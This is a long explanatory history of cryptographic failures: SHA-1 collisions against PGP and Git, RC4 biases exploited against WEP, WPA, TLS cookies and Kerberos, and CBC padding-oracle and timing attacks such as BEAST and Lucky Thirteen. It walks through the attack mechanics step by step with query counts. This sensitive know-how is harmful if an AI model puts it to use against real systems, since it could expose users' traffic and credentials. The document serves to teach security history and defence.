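Leurent and Peyrin targeted PGP, a system for encrypting and signing email in which users sign each other's keys to vouch for the owner's identity. They made one key with the name of a victim, Alice, and another with both the name of the attacker, Bob, and a small photograph. Someone who vouches for Bob signs his key once together with his name and once together with the photograph, and Bob wants the second signature.

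Alice's key is 8,192 bits long and Bob's is 6,144, so the same bytes after the collision fall into different fields in each. The bytes of Bob's photograph are part of the long number in Alice's key. In Bob's key, the end of that number and Alice's name come after the end of the photograph, where image viewers ignore them. Bob's key with the photograph therefore has the same hash as Alice's key with her name, and the attacker can copy a third party's signature from Bob's key to Alice's. The attacker then holds a key that the third party appears to have certified as Alice's.

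The names come after the collision, unlike in a web certificate, so an attacker can reuse one computation against any number of victims. But few people still relied on PGP users vouching for each other, and only about 1 percent of the certifications issued by users in 2019 and posted on public servers used SHA-1. GnuPG, the main free version of PGP, began rejecting recent SHA-1 certifications in its modern branch in November 2019, before the researchers announced the attack. They demonstrated it on their own keys, which they dated far in the future to prevent misuse, and reported no victims.

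### How good were the forecasts?

In October 2012, *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* on Schneier on Security reprinted a forecast by Jesse Walker of Intel. Walker assumed that Stevens's attack needed 2^60 SHA-1 computations of 2^14 processor cycles each, or 2^74 cycles in total. That would take 8,192 years on one server, which rented for about $350 a year. He also assumed that servers would double in power every eighteen months while rents stayed the same. On these assumptions, a collision would cost $2.77 million in 2012, $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021. He concluded that organized criminals could afford a collision by 2018, and that a university project could afford one by 2021.

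On Walker's curve, a collision in 2017 costs about $275,000, which happens to match the cost of SHAttered's main phase with average luck. By 2020 his curve had fallen to about $69,000, but Leurent and Peyrin could produce a collision for $11,000. Walker had warned that his estimates could be too high, because they left out graphics cards and any further improvement in the mathematics.

The match in 2017 was partly luck, because Walker's errors roughly canceled out. A reader pointed out that a current processor needed about 2^8 cycles per hash, not the 2^14 Walker had assumed, and Stevens and colleagues measured speeds consistent with the lower figure. On its own, this error would have made Walker's price about 70 times too high. But another reader noted that Amazon's rental price was for a server roughly ten times weaker than the one Walker had described, and the actual attack took about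 eight times as many computations as he had assumed.

Some readers were much more alarmed. One bet that a government would break SHA-1 within a year. Another estimated that $19,000 worth of specialized Bitcoin chips could compute as many hashes as the attack needed in under two weeks, though he admitted that these chips could not run the attack itself. No public collision appeared for more than four years, but a secret one would have been affordable. Leurent and Peyrin estimate that a cluster of PlayStation 3 consoles could have run their chosen-prefix attack in 2010 for a few million dollars. The hardware existed, but public researchers lacked the method. At about that time, Flame's developers were using their own chosen-prefix method against MD5.

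Leurent and Peyrin also predicted that a chosen-prefix collision would cost less than $10,000 by 2025. Chacon (2026), in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, still estimated that a deliberate collision would cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. He gave no calculation, and his figure is higher than the cost of an ordinary collision in 2020.

### Why SHA-1 stayed in use

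In March 2006, before anyone had found a collision, NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical and to use its successors, the SHA-2 family, after 2010. NIST (2022) lists this instruction and later ones from 2012 and 2015 that again told agencies to stop.

Companies moved more slowly. Stevens and colleagues wrote that a key reason many industry players were reluctant to switch was that finding a collision "has seemed to be impractical for the past eleven years". Leurent and Peyrin add that ordinary collisions are hard to turn into an attack on a protocol and that switching is expensive. These reasons described the danger fairly at the time, but they left out how long a switch takes. When the collision arrived in 2017, up to 10 percent of credit card payment systems still depended on SHA-1 certificates. Three years later, 3 percent of the million most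 popular websites still used SHA-1 to sign the opening messages of a connection, as did about 17 percent of servers for SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote machines. Attacking these connections would require a new collision within seconds or minutes, which nobody can do. But a server that merely accepts SHA-1 is also at risk, because an attacker who intercepts the connection can force both sides to use it.

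### Retirement

In December 2022 NIST set a deadline of 31 December 2030, 25 years after Wang's attack, for ending all use of SHA-1. After that date, the federal government won't buy cryptographic modules that still use it. Until then, agencies may use SHA-1 where collisions don't matter, such as in generating random numbers. NIST's transition plan cites the 2020 attack as evidence that the danger had spread to other applications. In 2023 the agency decided to remove SHA-1 from its hash standard, but work on the revision had not begun, according to a page last updated in February 2025 (NIST, 2023). NIST will keep the specification available for handling data that SHA-1 already protects.

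Some uses of SHA-1 have continued despite the switch away from it. Firefox no longer accepts SHA-1 signatures on certificates, but according to a developer's comment in Mozilla's *SHA1 removal due to new NIST requirements*, the browser had to turn SHA-1 signatures back on only for browser extensions, which Mozilla was still signing with SHA-1.

The largest system that still relies on SHA-1 is Git, which most programmers use to track changes to their code. Git names every file and every saved version by its SHA-1 hash, and each version includes the hash of the one before, so changing the hash function affects almost everything in Git. Its developers plan to make SHA-256, a member of the SHA-2 family, the default for new projects in version 3.0. The hardest part is getting old and new projects to work together. One of the developers, carlson (2025), estimated in *When should we release Git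 3.0?* that this would take 200 to 400 patches, of which about 100 were done by that September.

Chacon thinks the change will take everyone a lot of time for almost no practical value. An attacker would have to get people to trust a harmless file before swapping it for a malicious one, as with Kaminsky's Ice and Fire. Leurent and Peyrin note that a signature on a Git version is in effect a signature on a SHA-1 hash, so it would cover the malicious file too. Git already checks for collisions with a program that Stevens helped write, which detects the 2020 attack. This supports Chacon's view of the present danger, but the program looks for traces of known kinds of attack, so a new kind might get past it.

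Nesbitt (2026) reported in *This Week in Source Control* on 2 December that the first preview of Git 2.98 was out, with two more releases due before 3.0. In the same week, Git for Windows added an option to compute SHA-1 faster.

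## RC4: small statistical biases that exposed Wi-Fi and web traffic

RC4, a stream cipher, failed more gradually than a hash function, which a single collision is enough to discredit. Each encrypted message leaked very little, so attackers had to collect a great many. Ronald Rivest designed RC4 in 1987, four years before he designed MD5. The design stayed secret until 1994, when someone anonymously posted the code to the Cypherpunks mailing list. RC4 was short and fast, and companies built it into Windows, Lotus Notes, Wi-Fi equipment and web browsers.

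### The algorithm

RC4 keeps a table S of the numbers 0 to 255 in scrambled order, and two positions in the table, i and j. All additions wrap around at 256, so 255 + 1 is 0.

```
Key setup
  S = 0, 1, 2, ..., 255
  j = 0
  for i = 0 to 255:
      j = j + S[i] + key[i mod key length]
      swap S[i] and S[j]

Output
  i = 0, j = 0
  for each byte of keystream:
      i = i + 1
      j = j + S[i]
      swap S[i] and S[j]
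      output S[ S[i] + S[j] ]
```

The sender XORs each byte of RC4's keystream with a byte of the message, which flips the message's bits wherever the keystream has a 1. A keystream byte of zero therefore leaves the message byte unchanged.

The table has about 2^1684 possible orders, and in 2001 the best known way to reconstruct it from the output required more than 2^700 steps. The successful attacks avoided this problem by exploiting patterns in the output. Key setup passes over the table only once, so the first bytes of the key strongly influence the first bytes of output. The output loop always starts with i and j at zero, which makes its first rounds less random than later ones. Each round moves at most two table entries, so nearby output bytes remain slightly related.

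### A byte that is zero too often

Mantin and Shamir showed in *A Practical Attack on Broadcast RC4* (2001) that the second byte of keystream is zero about twice as often as it should be. Suppose key setup leaves a number X in position 1 and a 0 in position 2. In the first round, i becomes 1 and j becomes X, and the swap puts X into position X. In the second round, i becomes 2, and j stays at X because the loop adds the 0 in position 2 to it. The swap then moves the 0 to position X and X to position 2. The loop adds the two swapped numbers, X + 0, and outputs the entry in position X, which is 0. The argument fails only if X is 2.

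Position 2 holds a 0 for about one key in 256, and the output is then certain. For all other keys the second byte is zero by chance, one time in 256. The total probability is

1/256 × 1 + 255/256 × 1/256 ≈ 2/256 = 1/128.

RSA's cryptographers had studied RC4 for more than 13 years, and outsiders for more than six, without noticing the bias in its second output byte. Mantin and Shamir attributed this to the usual way of testing a cipher, which was to generate billions of bytes from one key and count how often each value occurred. Such a stream has only one second byte, so the test could not reveal the bias. The bias is obvious to anyone who looks at the second byte under a few hundred different keys.

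An eavesdropper can use the bias when someone sends the same message many times under different keys, for example as an email to many recipients. The true second byte of the message appears in the ciphertexts about twice as often as any other value. With 256 ciphertexts, the attacker expects to see the right value twice and each of the 255 wrong values once, so some wrong value will probably appear more often by chance. With 8,192, the right value should appear about 64 times and each wrong one about 32 times, and even the most common wrong value usually appears only about 50 times. Virus Bulletin's *'NOMORE' attack makes RC4 a little weaker again* (2015) similarly estimates that a few thousand ciphertexts are enough.

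Weaker biases take far more data to detect. Mantin and Shamir showed that detecting a bias that raises an event's probability p by a fraction q takes on the order of 1/(pq²) samples. For the second byte, p is 1/256 and q is 1, which gives 256 samples. Maitra, Paul and Sen Gupta proved in *Attack on Broadcast RC4 Revisited* (2011) that bytes 3 to 255 are also biased towards zero, although Mantin and Shamir had believed that later bytes had no comparable bias. For these bytes q is only about 1/256, which gives about 17 million (2^24) samples. AlFardan, Bernstein and colleagues simulated an attack with that many encryptions in *On the Security of RC4 in TLS* (2013) and could reliably recover some bytes of the message.

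### Weak keys

People had noticed problems with the key setup much earlier. Roos (1995), in *Cryptanalysis of RC4*, a post to the Cypherpunks list, reported that keys starting with the bytes 0, 0, 253 produced a keystream starting with two zeros 14 percent of the time, compared with 0.0015 percent by chance. An attacker who saw such a keystream could search only those keys. This reduced the work of finding a key by about 11 bits, but the attacker needed 62 million messages with known contents. Roos called the attack "almost-feasible".

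RSA Data Security replied the same week. In *RSA's comments on RC4 weak keys* (1995), the company said its researchers had known of the property for over a year and that it did not compromise RSA's own products. The company compared it to the attack on DES that needs an enormous amount of known text, and said it had always given licensees advice that overcame the limitation. This was a fair answer to Roos's attack, but it relied on designers receiving and following the advice.

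### Wi-Fi keys

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), the first encryption standard for Wi-Fi, encrypts each packet separately with its own RC4 key because Wi-Fi often loses packets. It makes each key by putting three changing bytes, called the initialization vector (IV), in front of a secret key that stays the same. The IV is sent unencrypted, so an eavesdropper knows the first three bytes of every packet's key and can carry out the first three steps of RC4's key setup.

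Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir (2001), in *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4*, showed how to get the secret bytes from this. When a packet's IV is 3, 255, N, where N can be anything, the first step of key setup swaps positions 0 and 3, and the second swaps positions 1 and 3. Position 0 now holds 3, position 1 holds 0 and position 3 holds 1. After the third step, j is N + 5. The fourth step uses the first secret byte, K. It sets j to N + 6 + K and moves the entry at that position into position 3. That entry is usually still N + 6 + K. If the rest of key setup leaves positions 0, 1 and 3 unchanged, the first byte of keystream is the entry in position 3, and the attacker subtracts N + 6 from it to get K.

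The three positions stay unchanged about 5 percent of the time. Otherwise the subtraction gives a roughly random number, but any particular wrong number comes up only about 0.4 percent of the time, so the right one soon becomes the most frequent result. About 60 suitable packets are usually enough. The attacker then knows four bytes of the key and can look for the fifth in the same way. Only 256 of the 16.7 million possible IVs have the right form for a given byte, so collecting 60 of them takes about four million packets.

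Fluhrer and his colleagues had not tried this on a network and wrote that they "do not claim that WEP is actually vulnerable". The same summer, Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin used the attack to recover the key of a working network, with its administrator's permission, and described how in *Using the Fluhrer, Mantin, and Shamir Attack to Break WEP*. They wrote a simulation in under two hours, and capturing packets took them the longest. They recovered the key less than a week after deciding to try the attack, including the wait for a $100 wireless card to be delivered.

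They also had to know the first byte of each message to get the first byte of keystream. Their first guesses were wrong, and the attack seemed not to work. Then they found that Wi-Fi adds a header starting with the same byte to almost every packet, which made the attack easier than they had expected. They needed five to six million packets, which a partly loaded network carries in a few hours. They cut this to about one million by using more kinds of IV and assuming that people choose keys made of ordinary letters.

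Beck and Tews (2009), in *Practical Attacks Against WEP and WPA*, compare the number of packets that successive attacks need for an even chance of finding a 104-bit key:

| Year | Attack | Packets |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir | 4,000,000 to 6,000,000 |
| 2004 | KoreK | 700,000 |
| 2007 | Tews, Weinmann and Pyshkin | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2009 | Beck and Tews | 24,200 |

KoreK, who posted a program to an Internet forum under that pseudonym, used 16 further relations between the key and the first two bytes of keystream, which made more packets useful. The 2007 attack used a relation that Andreas Klein had found two years earlier. It gives the right value with probability 1.37/256, compared with 1/256 for a random guess, but it works for every packet. Tews and his colleagues also adapted it to give sums of key bytes instead of single bytes. Earlier attackers had to get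 each byte right before they could work on the next, and after a mistake they had to go through all the packets again. With sums, correcting a mistake took a dozen subtractions. On a fast network, an attacker could collect enough packets in under a minute.

Beck and Tews combined KoreK's relations with this method. The roughly 200-fold reduction since 2001 came from extracting more information from each packet, with almost no contribution from faster computers.

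In July 2005 an intruder first broke into the computers of TJX, an American retailer, and eventually reached data from an estimated 45 million payment cards. The stores used WEP, and TJX believed the intruder had first entered through the wireless networks of two stores, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Report of an Investigation into the Security, Collection and Retention of Personal* (2007). That doesn't establish how the intruder got past WEP, but KoreK's program had been public since 2004. TJX decided at the end of September to replace WEP. Datamation's *WLAN security blamed for TJX payment card breach* quotes the investigators' conclusion that "the risk of breach was foreseeable".

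RSA blamed WEP, not RC4. InternetNews' *RSA Unveils WEP Security Breakthrough* reported that RSA and a partner company, Hifn, said the keys for different packets were too similar. *RC4* (Trei, 2001), a mailing-list post by an RSA employee, quoted Rivest's two remedies: hashing the secret key together with the IV, or discarding the first 256 bytes of keystream. Either would have stopped the 2001 attack. SSL, the protocol that became TLS, was safe from that attack because it already hashed its keys. But hashing the key does not remove biases that appear under random keys, such as the one in the second byte.

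WEP's successor, Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), came out in 2003 and still used RC4 in a mode called TKIP, a modified WEP meant as a temporary replacement. TKIP mixes the secret key and a packet counter thoroughly, but it sets the first three bytes of each key from the counter alone, to avoid the IVs that had exposed WEP. This restriction made the keystream more biased. Vanhoef and Piessens (2015), in *All Your Biases Belong to Us*, used those biases to attack a TKIP network in about an hour. They got a server to send the victim the same packet about ten million times, each time under a new key, and ranked nearly 2^30 guesses at its 12 unknown bytes. Four of those bytes were a checksum, so they could discard wrong guesses without contacting anyone. From the decrypted packet they derived a key that let them read and forge packets going to the victim.

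### A refuge for web traffic

Because the WEP attack didn't apply to TLS, TLS connections continued to use RC4, and its use grew after 2011. Many commentators recommended it as a way to avoid attacks on CBC, such as BEAST in 2011 and Lucky Thirteen in early 2013. CBC is the usual method of chaining blocks in a block cipher, and RC4 has no blocks to chain. AlFardan and his colleagues cite an analysis of 16 billion TLS connections in which about half the traffic used RC4.

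They then showed that the keystream biases also threatened TLS. Their target was a cookie, the short secret that a browser sends with each request to show that its user has logged in. When the victim visits a malicious page, a script there makes the browser send many requests to another site, such as the victim's bank. The script can't read the cookie, but the browser attaches it to each request, and the attacker records the encrypted traffic.

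One version of the attack used biases in the first 256 bytes of keystream, which the team had measured over 2^44 random keys. With 2^32 connections, it recovered nearly all of the first 220 bytes of data after the opening TLS message. But browsers send so many headers before the cookie that it usually fell after those 220 bytes, and each sample required a new connection.

The other version could recover a cookie anywhere in the stream. It used biases that Scott Fluhrer and David McGrew found in 2000. Certain pairs of neighboring bytes, such as two zeros, appear slightly too often or too rarely throughout RC4's output. The probability of such a pair is about 2^-16, and the bias changes it by a fraction of about 2^-8, so the 1/(pq²) formula gives 2^32 samples. To recover all 16 characters of a cookie every time, the team needed about three times as many, or 14 billion (13 × 2^30). Their browser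 sent six million requests an hour, so the attack would have taken about 2,000 hours, or twelve weeks. They simulated the recovery and measured the request rate on a real network, but didn't run the whole attack.

AlFardan and his colleagues wrote that this "should not be considered a practical threat", but that it would be dangerous to assume nobody would improve on it. On their website, they called it "a truism that attacks only get better with time" and said they expected significant improvements. In their paper, they named a likely one, which was to combine Fluhrer and McGrew's biases with another long-lasting bias that Itsik Mantin had found in 2005. They called it an interesting open problem whether anyone could do this.

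They recommended dropping RC4 from TLS as soon as possible. Microsoft turned it off by default in a preview of Windows 8.1, and Google worked on supporting a newer version of TLS with better ciphers. The Linux vendor Red Hat rated the problem "medium" and closed its bug report that September, marking it as one it would not fix (Sidhpurwala, 2013, *CVE-2013-2566 SSL/TLS*).

### From 2,000 hours to 75

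Vanhoef and Piessens solved the open problem in 2015. Mantin's bias is towards the pattern ABSAB, in which a pair of bytes AB comes up again after a short gap S. For a gap of g bytes, the probability that the pair repeats is

2^-16 × (1 + 2^-8 × e^((-4 - 8g)/256)),

so the effect fades as the gap grows. When the keystream repeats itself, it cancels out if the attacker XORs the two stretches of ciphertext, and what remains is the XOR of the two stretches of message. If the attacker already knows one stretch, this gives the other. Most of the time the keystream doesn't repeat and the result is wrong, but the right answer comes up slightly more often than any other.

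The attacker therefore needs known text close to the cookie. Browsers of the time kept secure cookies secret, but an attacker who controlled the network could still add or delete cookies through an unencrypted page of the same site. Vanhoef and Piessens deleted all the other cookies, so that the target came straight after predictable headers, and then added their own cookies after it. With known text on both sides and gaps of up to 128 bytes, they had 258 ABSAB estimates for each pair of bytes. Each estimate is weaker than the Fluhrer-McGrew biases, but together they are much stronger. To combine them, the researchers calculated how likely each possible pair of message bytes was under each bias and multiplied the results.

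Their program also listed the 2^23 most likely cookies (about eight million) in order of likelihood and tried them on the website one by one, so the attack could succeed even if the most likely cookie was wrong. Websites usually limit guesses at passwords but not at cookies, because a random cookie is normally too hard to guess. At 20,000 tries a second, the whole list took less than seven minutes.

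With these changes, the attack needed 9 × 2^27 requests, about 1.2 billion, to succeed 94 percent of the time, a twelfth of the 2013 figure. The researchers also made the browser send 4,450 requests a second, up from about 1,700. At that rate, collecting 1.2 billion takes 75 hours. When they ran the attack against a test website, it took only 52 hours, and the right cookie was number 46,229 on the list. This was the first demonstrated attack on RC4 in TLS. Vanhoef and Piessens had found many new biases, but the attack used only ones that had been public for ten years or more.

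### "Little to no practical use"

Virus Bulletin, a security publication, praised the research but judged the attack on web traffic to be "of little to no practical use" and "still rather theoretical", despite the demonstration. The time the attack took depended on the connection between the victim and the website, so a faster computer would not shorten it. An attacker who could insert scripts into someone's browser for more than three days could probably do much worse than decrypt one cookie. Virus Bulletin thought RC4 should be dropped because protocols should meet very high standards, not because anyone could break it in practice.

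The objection about time is weaker than it looks. As the researchers note on their website, RC4 NOMORE, the attack still works when the encryption key changes, so an attacker can spread the requests over weeks for as long as the cookie stays valid. The objection that other attacks were easier is harder to answer. A script in an unencrypted page can't read a bank's cookie, so the attack did give an attacker something new. But someone who controlled a victim's network often had easier options, such as keeping the victim on an unencrypted copy of the site. No victims of the attack are publicly known.

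So Virus Bulletin was probably right about the danger in July 2015. It called the attack theoretical because of the effort and conditions required, though the researchers had already carried it out. It still advised people to avoid RC4 wherever possible. The difficulty of the attack would have been a poor reason to wait, because the time needed had just fallen by a factor of about 30 in two years.

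### The ban in TLS, and Kerberos

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, prohibited RC4 in every version of the protocol in February 2015, five months before the 75-hour attack became public. About 30 percent of TLS connections still used RC4 that month. The major browsers then disabled it, and by October 2017 the share was below 1 percent, according to RC4 NOMORE.

RC4 lasted much longer in Kerberos, the system that Windows networks use to check who may use which service. The problem there is password guessing. Anyone with an ordinary account can ask for a ticket to a service, and part of the ticket is encrypted with a key made from the service account's password. In an attack called Kerberoasting, the attacker takes the ticket away and tries passwords until one decrypts it. This needs one ticket instead of a billion ciphertexts, and it would work just as well if RC4's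 keystream were perfectly random.

RC4 makes password guessing faster because of how Windows turns the password into a key. For RC4, Windows hashes the password once with MD4, an older relative of MD5, and adds nothing specific to the account. For AES, it mixes in the account's name and normally repeats the hashing 4,096 times, so each guess takes far more computation. A weak password is still at risk with AES, and a long random one is safe with either cipher.

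In September 2025 Senator Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Microsoft, saying that hackers had used Kerberoasting in 2024 against Ascension, a hospital company, and stolen the data of 5.6 million patients. That December Microsoft announced that Windows domain controllers, the servers that issue the tickets, would stop using RC4 by default by mid-2026. Updates in January 2026 began to warn administrators about accounts that still depended on it. Microsoft scheduled the new default for April, with a temporary option to undo it that would be removed in July. Administrators can still allow RC4 for individual accounts whose software supports nothing else.

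## Padding errors in CBC encryption: from a 2002 paper to POODLE

Attacks on cipher block chaining (CBC) drove many websites to RC4. In most of these attacks, the attackers sent altered messages to a server and watched how it rejected them. None of the attacks required breaking the block cipher itself.

### How CBC and its padding work

A block cipher always turns the same block into the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper could see where a message repeats itself. CBC prevents this. The sender XORs each message block with the ciphertext block before it and encrypts the result. For the first block, the sender uses an extra starting block, the initialization vector (IV). With E for encrypting one block and D for decrypting it:

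ciphertext block = E(message block XOR previous ciphertext block)

message block = D(ciphertext block) XOR previous ciphertext block

The second formula means that anyone can flip a bit in a message block, without knowing the key, by flipping the same bit in the preceding ciphertext block.

Messages rarely fill their last block, so the sender adds padding. The sender fills one missing byte with 01, two with 02 02, and three with 03 03 03. After decrypting, the receiver reads the last byte, checks that the padding has the right form, and removes it.

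### One byte by hand

In his 2002 paper *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, Serge Vaudenay showed that an attacker can recover whole messages if a server reveals whether their padding is valid. Cryptographers call such a server a padding oracle.

Suppose an attacker has intercepted a message and wants to decrypt the last byte of one block. The ciphertext block before it ends in 5a in hexadecimal, where a byte runs from 00 to ff. The attacker sends the server a made-up block followed by the target block, trying 00, 01, 02 and so on as the made-up block's last byte. The server reports a padding error each time until that byte is 30.

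The decrypted message now has valid padding, so its last byte is almost certainly 01. The server got that 01 by XORing 30 with the last byte of D(target block), so the last byte of D(target block) is 30 XOR 01 = 31. Decrypting the real message XORs that same byte with 5a, which gives the message byte 31 XOR 5a = 6b, the letter k.

One of the 256 possible values must work, and the attacker needs 128 queries on average. Occasionally the padding is valid because the message happens to end in 02 02. To rule this out, the attacker changes the second-to-last byte and queries again, since that change would make 02 02 padding invalid but would not affect 01.

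To find the next byte, the attacker sets the last byte of the made-up block to 33, because 31 XOR 33 = 02, and varies the byte before it until the server accepts the padding 02 02. Repeating this for each byte decrypts an 8-byte block in about 1,024 queries and a 16-byte AES block in about 2,048. An 8-byte block has 2^64 possible values, but the oracle lets the attacker find each byte separately, so the numbers of guesses for each byte are added rather than multiplied.

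### Why TLS seemed safe

To let the receiver detect changes, TLS adds a message authentication code (MAC), a tag computed with a secret key, to each message. The sender computes the MAC first, then pads, and then encrypts, so the MAC doesn't cover the padding, and the receiver has to remove the padding before checking the MAC.

In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that this order was safe with CBC. Paterson noted in *Authenticated Encryption in TLS* (2013) that the proof assumed random IVs, which TLS 1.0 did not use, and left out padding. Attackers later exploited both gaps. Vaudenay had presented his idea informally the evening before Krawczyk's talk. In September 2001 Bodo Möller, a developer of the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, warned the designers of TLS that Krawczyk's conclusion failed if an attacker could tell a padding error from a MAC error. OpenSSL's *Security of CBC Ciphersuites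 in SSL/TLS* (2004) reprints his message.

Two features of TLS limited the attack. TLS encrypted its error messages, so an eavesdropper could not read which error had occurred. Either error also ended the session, and the next session used a new key. An attacker therefore got one guess at the last byte of a block, with a 1-in-256 chance of being right, before having to start again. Vaudenay wrote that the attack was "not so practical" against TLS, but it worked against WTLS, the version for mobile phones, which sent padding errors unencrypted and usually kept the session open.

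Möller thought an attacker might still learn the type of error from a server's log files, perhaps just from how fast they grew. In December 2001 OpenSSL started reporting both errors as the same one.

### Timing the errors

In *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel* (2003), Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues overcame both obstacles. OpenSSL checked the MAC only if the padding was valid, so it took longer to reject a message with valid padding. The researchers put random blocks in front of their two blocks to make the message as long as TLS allowed, about 18,000 bytes, which lengthened the MAC check. Over a local network, the error message took an average of 23.6 milliseconds to arrive when the padding was valid and 21.6 when it was invalid. Single measurements varied by almost as much as this difference, so the researchers repeated each guess until the evidence was strong enough.

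The researchers could not stop TLS from ending the session, so they targeted a secret that the victim's software sent again in every session. Outlook Express, Microsoft's email program, checked for mail every five minutes by default, sent the password once for each folder, and carried on after errors. With five folders, that gave the attacker 60 sessions an hour, or 300 if the user had set the program to check every minute. The key changed each session, but the password stayed in the same place, so what the attacker learned in one session was still useful in the next.

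The attack needed 4,239 sessions for an even chance of recovering eight random bytes. With a dictionary of 712,786 eight-letter words, it could try the most likely letters first and needed only 166 sessions, or about half an hour if the victim's email program checked for mail every minute. The attacker had to intercept the victim's traffic and be close to the server. Outlook Express preferred RC4, so the researchers had to set up their server to accept only CBC.

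The researchers found that the timing difference was even easier to see in OpenSSL versions with the 2001 fix than in earlier ones. In February 2003, OpenSSL released another fix, which computed a MAC even when the padding was wrong.

McLellan (2003) passed on two reactions from the news site Slashdot in a mailing-list post, *Swiss Researchers Find A Hole In SSL*. Some said the flaw affected only webmail, not banking or card payments. This was roughly right, since the banking systems Canvel and colleagues knew of had further protections. Others said the flaw was in the implementation, not the protocol. The researchers disagreed, arguing that a protocol with so many ways to make this mistake was itself at fault. Programmers had tried to fix the problem after Vaudenay's attack and had still got it wrong a year later.

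### Servers that answered every query

Outside TLS, attackers often faced neither obstacle. In *Practical Padding Oracle Attacks*, Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong (2010) examined web frameworks, the toolkits programmers use to build websites. Many of these encrypted data with CBC, stored it in the user's browser and decrypted it when the browser sent it back. The server kept using the same key and answered as many requests as the attacker sent. Some servers displayed the padding error in full, so Rizzo and Duong could find likely targets by searching Google for the text of Java's error message.

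They found padding oracles in JavaServer Faces, Ruby on Rails and ESAPI, a toolkit meant to help programmers avoid security mistakes. They also found some on websites that used CAPTCHAs, the distorted pictures of letters used to keep out automated programs. These sites put the encrypted answer in the same web page as the picture, so a program could decrypt the answer without looking at the picture.

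Rizzo and Duong also used the oracle to encrypt. The attacker picks a random last ciphertext block and uses the oracle to find its block-cipher decryption. XORing this with the desired message block gives the ciphertext block that must come before the random one. The attacker repeats this with each new block, working back to the start of the message. The result decrypts to a message the attacker chose, although the first block may be garbage if the attacker can't set the IV.

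Duong and Rizzo then attacked ASP.NET, Microsoft's web framework, which ran an estimated 25 percent of websites. *Cryptography in the Web* (2011) describes how they forged an encrypted request for the file that held a site's secret keys. The server returned error 500 for invalid padding and error 404 otherwise, and they used this difference to forge the block with the file's name in about 2,048 requests. They then tried random first blocks until one decrypted to one of four two-byte codes that the server accepted. This took another 16,384 requests on average, for a total of about 18,432. Another part of ASP.NET sometimes returned the decrypted data itself, and using it reduced the total to fewer than 2,000. With the keys, an attacker could log in as any user, including the administrator.

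Microsoft's first workaround hid the padding errors but didn't stop the faster attack, which a later patch blocked. Rizzo and Duong had decrypted data in much the same way as Vaudenay, and were surprised that nobody had found the problem in such popular software in the eight years since his paper.

### BEAST

Rizzo and Duong's next attack, BEAST, exploited a different weakness in CBC. SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 used a random IV only for the first message of a connection. After that, the last ciphertext block of each message served as the IV for the next, so an eavesdropper knew the IV before the victim encrypted the message.

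Suppose the attacker guesses that an earlier message block was X. Let A be the ciphertext block before it and B the latest ciphertext block. The attacker gets the victim to send X XOR A XOR B as the next block. The victim's computer XORs this with B, which cancels the B, and encrypts X XOR A. If the guess was right, the computer encrypted the same value the first time, so the attacker sees the same ciphertext block again.

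Phillip Rogaway pointed out this problem with CBC in 1995. In February 2002 Möller noted that it applied to TLS, after the cryptographer Wei Dai had raised it for SSH. In 2004 OpenSSL's page still described such attacks as "not really feasible" for most applications. The attacker had to choose what the victim encrypted in the middle of a connection, and could only test guesses at a whole block. OpenSSL had nevertheless begun sending an empty message before each real one in May 2002, so that nobody could predict the IV. Some software, notably Internet Explorer, rejected the empty messages, and within three months OpenSSL let programmers turn this defense off. TLS 1.1 fixed the problem properly in 2006 by giving every message its own IV.

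Duong and Rizzo (2011), in *Here Come The ⊕ Ninjas*, got the victim's browser to supply the chosen text. As in the later attacks on RC4, a script made the browser send requests, and the browser attached a secret cookie to each one. The attacker could adjust the request's length so that only the cookie's first byte fell into a block whose other bytes were known, which left 256 possible blocks to test. The attacker then moved the cookie along by one byte and repeated the process. The attack also needed a way around the browser rule that limits how one site's scripts can use a connection to another site.

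The Register (2011) reported that they planned to decrypt a PayPal login cookie at a conference in Buenos Aires that September. They had built a working attack on a TLS flaw with a long history. On the day of the demonstration, Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, stressed in ImperialViolet's *Chrome and the BEAST* (2011) that the flaw was not new and that they had never claimed it was.

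The flaw had been public for sixteen years, and the standard had included a fix for five of them. But according to Paterson, most browsers still supported only SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 in 2013. When Rogaway described the problem, browsers were just starting to run scripts. The people who later judged the attack infeasible did not foresee how much control a script would give an attacker over what a browser encrypts. Most browsers responded by sending the first byte of each message separately, which gave the same protection as the empty message and caused fewer compatibility problems.

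### Lucky Thirteen

After the timing attack of 2003, TLS servers were supposed to check the MAC even when the padding was wrong. But the server uses the padding to find where the message ends, so with bad padding it doesn't know which bytes to check. The TLS 1.1 and 1.2 specifications recommended treating such a message as if it had no padding. They acknowledged that this left a small timing difference, but described it as "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

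AlFardan and Paterson, in *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), exploited differences in how long a TLS server takes to compute a MAC. Their attacker sends 64 bytes of ciphertext after the IV, with the target block at the end. TLS numbers its padding from zero, so valid padding is 00, 01 01, 02 02 02 and so on. The server decrypts the ciphertext, removes the padding, sets aside the last 20 remaining bytes as the MAC, and puts 13 bytes of header information in front of the rest. It then computes a MAC for the result using SHA-1, which takes four calls to the compression function for up to 55 bytes and five for 56 to 119 bytes.

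| Decrypted message ends in | Bytes to check | Compression calls |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid padding | 13 + 44 = 57 | 5 |
| 00 | 13 + 43 = 56 | 5 |
| 01 01 | 13 + 42 = 55 | 4 |

The server therefore rejects a message ending in 01 01 about a microsecond sooner than the other two. Longer valid padding has the same effect but rarely occurs by chance. The attack is named after the 13 bytes of header it depends on.

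To produce 01 01, the attacker has to get two bytes right at once, which can take 2^16 guesses. AlFardan and Paterson needed about 2^7 measurements of each guess to detect the difference on a local network. Each measurement ended a session, so the attack took about 8.4 million (2^23) sessions, all carrying the same secret. They wrote that this version "would seem to present only a theoretical threat".

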